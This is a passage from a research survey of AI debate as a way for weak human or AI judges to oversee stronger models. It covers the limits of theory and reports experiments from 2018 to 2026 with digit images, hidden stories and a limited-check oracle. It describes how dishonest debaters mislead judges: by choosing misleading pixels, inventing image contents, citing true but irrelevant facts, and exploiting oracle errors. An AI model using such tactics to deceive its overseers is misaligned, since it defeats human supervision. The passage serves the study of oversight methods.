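Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*, meaning that no protocol can do much better on any individual question if human judgement is a black box. Their theorem is narrower, because it concerns one fixed tree whose final questions are all different. If the 970,299 final claims contained only 1,000 different questions, 1,000 judgements would settle them all, however fragile the argument was.

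The bound also applies directly only to the argument, not to the claim. Reversing some answers in step 5 changes the conclusion of this particular tree, but it changes whether the original claim is true only if the tree would be a valid argument whatever people answered. If the argument is valid only because of how people actually judge, someone might be able to settle the claim another way, with fewer questions.

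The proof can reverse any set of answers that the checker is unlikely to look at, even if the reversed answers don't resemble human judgement. People who reject one paper because of a faulty method would probably reject every paper that used it, and Bob might soon come across one of those papers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as classical interactive proofs require, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption would help.

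They also ask whether Bob could exploit Alice's limited computing power, given that he can solve the same problems she can. In step 5, Alice has to argue convincingly as if the reversed answers were still true. This might be too hard for her in some cases, but in the odd-count example, the liar only has to run the honest prover's program with one answer changed.

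## 2018 to 2026: experiments with judges who see little

The theorems assume that debaters play well and that the judge's few checks give the right answer. Experimenters have tested how well human and AI judges do by hiding most of the facts from them and showing the debaters everything.

### A digit seen through a few pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first such test in their 2018 paper, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six of an image's 784 pixels. The researchers trained it on pixels picked at random from the pen strokes, then left it unchanged. Two programs saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing a pixel to reveal. They couldn't misreport a pixel. Before every move, each program searched thousands of continuations. A program won if the judge rated its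 digit more likely than its opponent's.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar can change his answer | Honest side wins, liar commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the third column, the liar won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit, so he could push whichever mistake the earlier pixels had made easiest. In the last column, he had to name his digit before the first pixel was revealed. With four pixels, this raised the honest side's win rate by 25 points, even though Irving and colleagues counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies would have worked.

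The honest debater also did better when it moved last. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of the time when it moved last but only 51.0% when it moved first, hardly better than random pixels. In most of the lies that still worked after a commitment, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

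Irving and colleagues also built a game for people that is closer to the theorems. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge cannot see. The players argue in words, and each may reveal one pixel per game. If Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to explain the green as something else, perhaps a blade of grass. Alice can reply that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. Lying was extremely difficult in informal games, but Irving and colleagues published no win rates.

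### Whether the second debater helps

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it could not show whether a single helper would have done as well. A new version in August 2026 made that comparison. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In one setup, a single helper named an answer and chose all four cells. In the other, a proposer named an answer and chose two cells, then an opponent chose the other two. Nobody had to be honest, so the helper or proposer named whatever answer would score best with the judge, and the experiment measured how often that answer was right.

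The judge had again learned from random cells. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, and a helper who can search them all will often find a set that makes a wrong answer look right. The last column shows the results when the helper still chose the answer but the cells were random.

| Images | One helper chooses the cells | Proposer and opponent choose | Chance chooses the cells |
|---|---|---|---|
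| Digits | 90.4% | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| Digits, altered | 72.0% | 93.0% | 94.7% |
| Clothing | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| Clothing, altered | 50.6% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Small photographs | 40.9% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Small photographs, altered | 31.5% | 40.3% | 44.4% |

(The alteration removes simple statistical differences between the kinds of image, such as average brightness.)

Debate beat the single helper on all six sets of images, by up to 23 points, but showing the judge random cells worked about as well as debate. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by stopping the proposer from using the rare misleading combinations of cells, and a helper who can't predict which cells the judge will see can't use them either. Evidence about a digit is also spread over much of the image, so a random sample usually supports the right answer, just as a random sample of invoices usually does when two-thirds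 of them are genuine. An opponent who can point to a decisive fact helps much more when there is only one such fact.

Debate's advantage over a single helper disappeared when the judges trained on the cells that the players chose. When these judges could also see the proposed answer, the single helper was right on 94.4% of the digits and the best form of debate on 94.1%. For altered clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 76.1%. The judges had learned to believe the answer most of the time while still penalising detectable lies. Their training used the right answer for every image, which a judge supervising an AI system on hard questions wouldn't have. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge fixed for this reason.

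### Stories the judge cannot read

Researchers have also limited how much of a text the judge sees. In early experiments with hard questions about long passages, one or two turns of debate did not help judges. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software guaranteed to be genuine.

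With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 sessions in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges of debates also saw less of the story, 3.5% on average instead of 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that an adviser whom nobody contradicts has to support everything with quotations, whereas a debater's claim gains weight if the opponent can't refute it. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, there was no significant difference between debate and a single adviser. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and was worse at misleading judges, who rejected the wrong answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for it and 60% of the time when a human adviser did.

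In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results with AI debaters by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues ran two further tests that are relevant to a judge with few queries. In one, letting human judges question the debaters between rounds did not improve accuracy, although the judges could ask about whatever they were least sure of. In the other, model judges did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. So the verified quotations accounted for much of the judges' accuracy, and the arguments around them helped the dishonest debater. Khan and colleagues warn that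 without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine kinds of question. When they hid an article from the judge, debate helped all judges except the weakest, though letting the judge read the article helped more. When they hid nothing, debate gave a judge weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. They consider hidden text an artificial handicap, because future AI systems will differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read.

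*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again hid the stories from the judge. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used debates about images with a "blind" judge, who has to rely on the debaters' descriptions. An eloquent debater can therefore mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the image.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used code and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge. Adding a critic to a single adviser helped the judge in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, judges checked far fewer claims when a critic took part. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

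Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on unfamiliar scientific topics, again with no hidden source. About half of the judges started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. There were only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

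### When a few checks made the judge worse

Unlike these experiments, one in April 2026 varied how many facts the judge could check. The hidden facts were three one-page descriptions of invented continents, including their states, wars and trade. Each of the 106 questions had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. For example, one question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's.

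Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, read the descriptions and debated each question for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could then ask a limited number of questions about whether the hidden text supported a particular statement. Another copy of the larger model, called the oracle, had the text and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

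| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, larger judge | Dishonest side wins, smaller judge | Debates per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested | 39 |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five checks than with none. Each question appears three times, so the 318 debates are weaker evidence than 318 separate questions would be. If we count each question once, the larger judge's increase from 1.9% to 8.8% is a little over two standard errors. The smaller judge's increase from 18.6% to 26.1% is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 checks is also weak evidence. If the dishonest side won 5.3% of the time, as it did with five checks, it would still lose 39 debates in a row about 12% of the time.

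Judges got some debates right without checks but wrong with them, and the transcripts of these debates showed two main problems. The first was wrong answers from the oracle, which accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed". Instead it answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar.

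The second problem was true but irrelevant facts, which accounted for about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes. The judge checked a true statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge concluded that this debater was right about the main question. In the blockade debate, for example, confirming that the country had lost its tin imports wouldn't settle whether its economy ended up stronger.

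*Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes* proposes repeating the experiment with a better oracle and stronger models, and acknowledges that the whole effect may come from the experiment's design. This is consistent with the results. With one check, the larger judge made 28 mistakes instead of six (1.9%). If 60% of the 22 extra mistakes came from the oracle, a perfect oracle would leave about 15 mistakes (4.7%). With only 106 different questions, the difference between 1.9% and 4.7% could be chance.

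The debates were also too easy for the larger judge. It was right 98% of the time without knowing anything about the invented worlds, so checks could hardly improve its accuracy. The liars may have argued badly. Khan and colleagues found that language models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer.

### How this differs from the theorems

In the halving debate and in cross-examination, the opponent directs the judge to the fact or step that decides the debate, so irrelevant facts can't mislead her. In the April experiment, the judge had to work out which statement mattered and had no rule for what to conclude from the answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the people who could ask their own questions didn't benefit from doing so either.

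The theorems also don't account for oracle errors, because Li and colleagues define the right answer to a basic question as whatever the oracle says. In their repeated debates, the judge rejects a claim if Alice loses even once, which makes the rule very sensitive to mistakes. With three levels and a fragility limit of 4, the judge needs 191 debates to catch a liar 95% of the time. If the oracle is wrong 1% of the time, an honest Alice will lose at least one of those debates 85% of the time, and the judge will reject her true claim.

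The judge could instead count how many debates Alice loses. An honest Alice would lose 1% of them and a lying Alice at least 2.5%, but the judge would need more than 800 debates to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error. The method works only if the oracle's mistakes are independent.

### What a test of the predicted scaling would need

Brown-Cohen and colleagues predict that the number of bits a judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of facts. None of these experiments tests this prediction, because none varies the amount of hidden information while keeping the type of question the same. The judges also read the entire debate, up to 900 words in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but the prediction is about a judge who reads a tiny part of a very long record.

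A suitable test could use computer-generated archives of 1,000, 30,000 and a million entries, and a claim that depends on every entry, such as whether a count is odd. A judge who sees only the claim would be right half the time, not 98% of the time. With cross-examination and an honest opponent, the judge should need to read 13 bits for the smallest archive and 23 for the largest. If the judge picked five entries to check without help, the chance of finding a single false one would be one in 200 for the smallest archive and one in 200,000 for the largest.

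A program should look up the entries so that the oracle makes no errors. The experimenters could then add errors at a known rate and measure their effect. Comparing checks chosen by the opponent, by the judge and at random would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right facts to check and how much comes from seeing any facts at all. The dishonest debater would also need training or a thorough search for the best lies, because any method looks good when the liar is weak.

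An experiment can test the results on fragility only if the opponent doesn't know where the lie is. In the example with 99 papers, a random check should then expose a false conclusion far more often when Alice says that 66 support the claim than when she says that 50 do.

An experiment also needs about 430 separate questions for each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. That is four times as many as the April experiment had.
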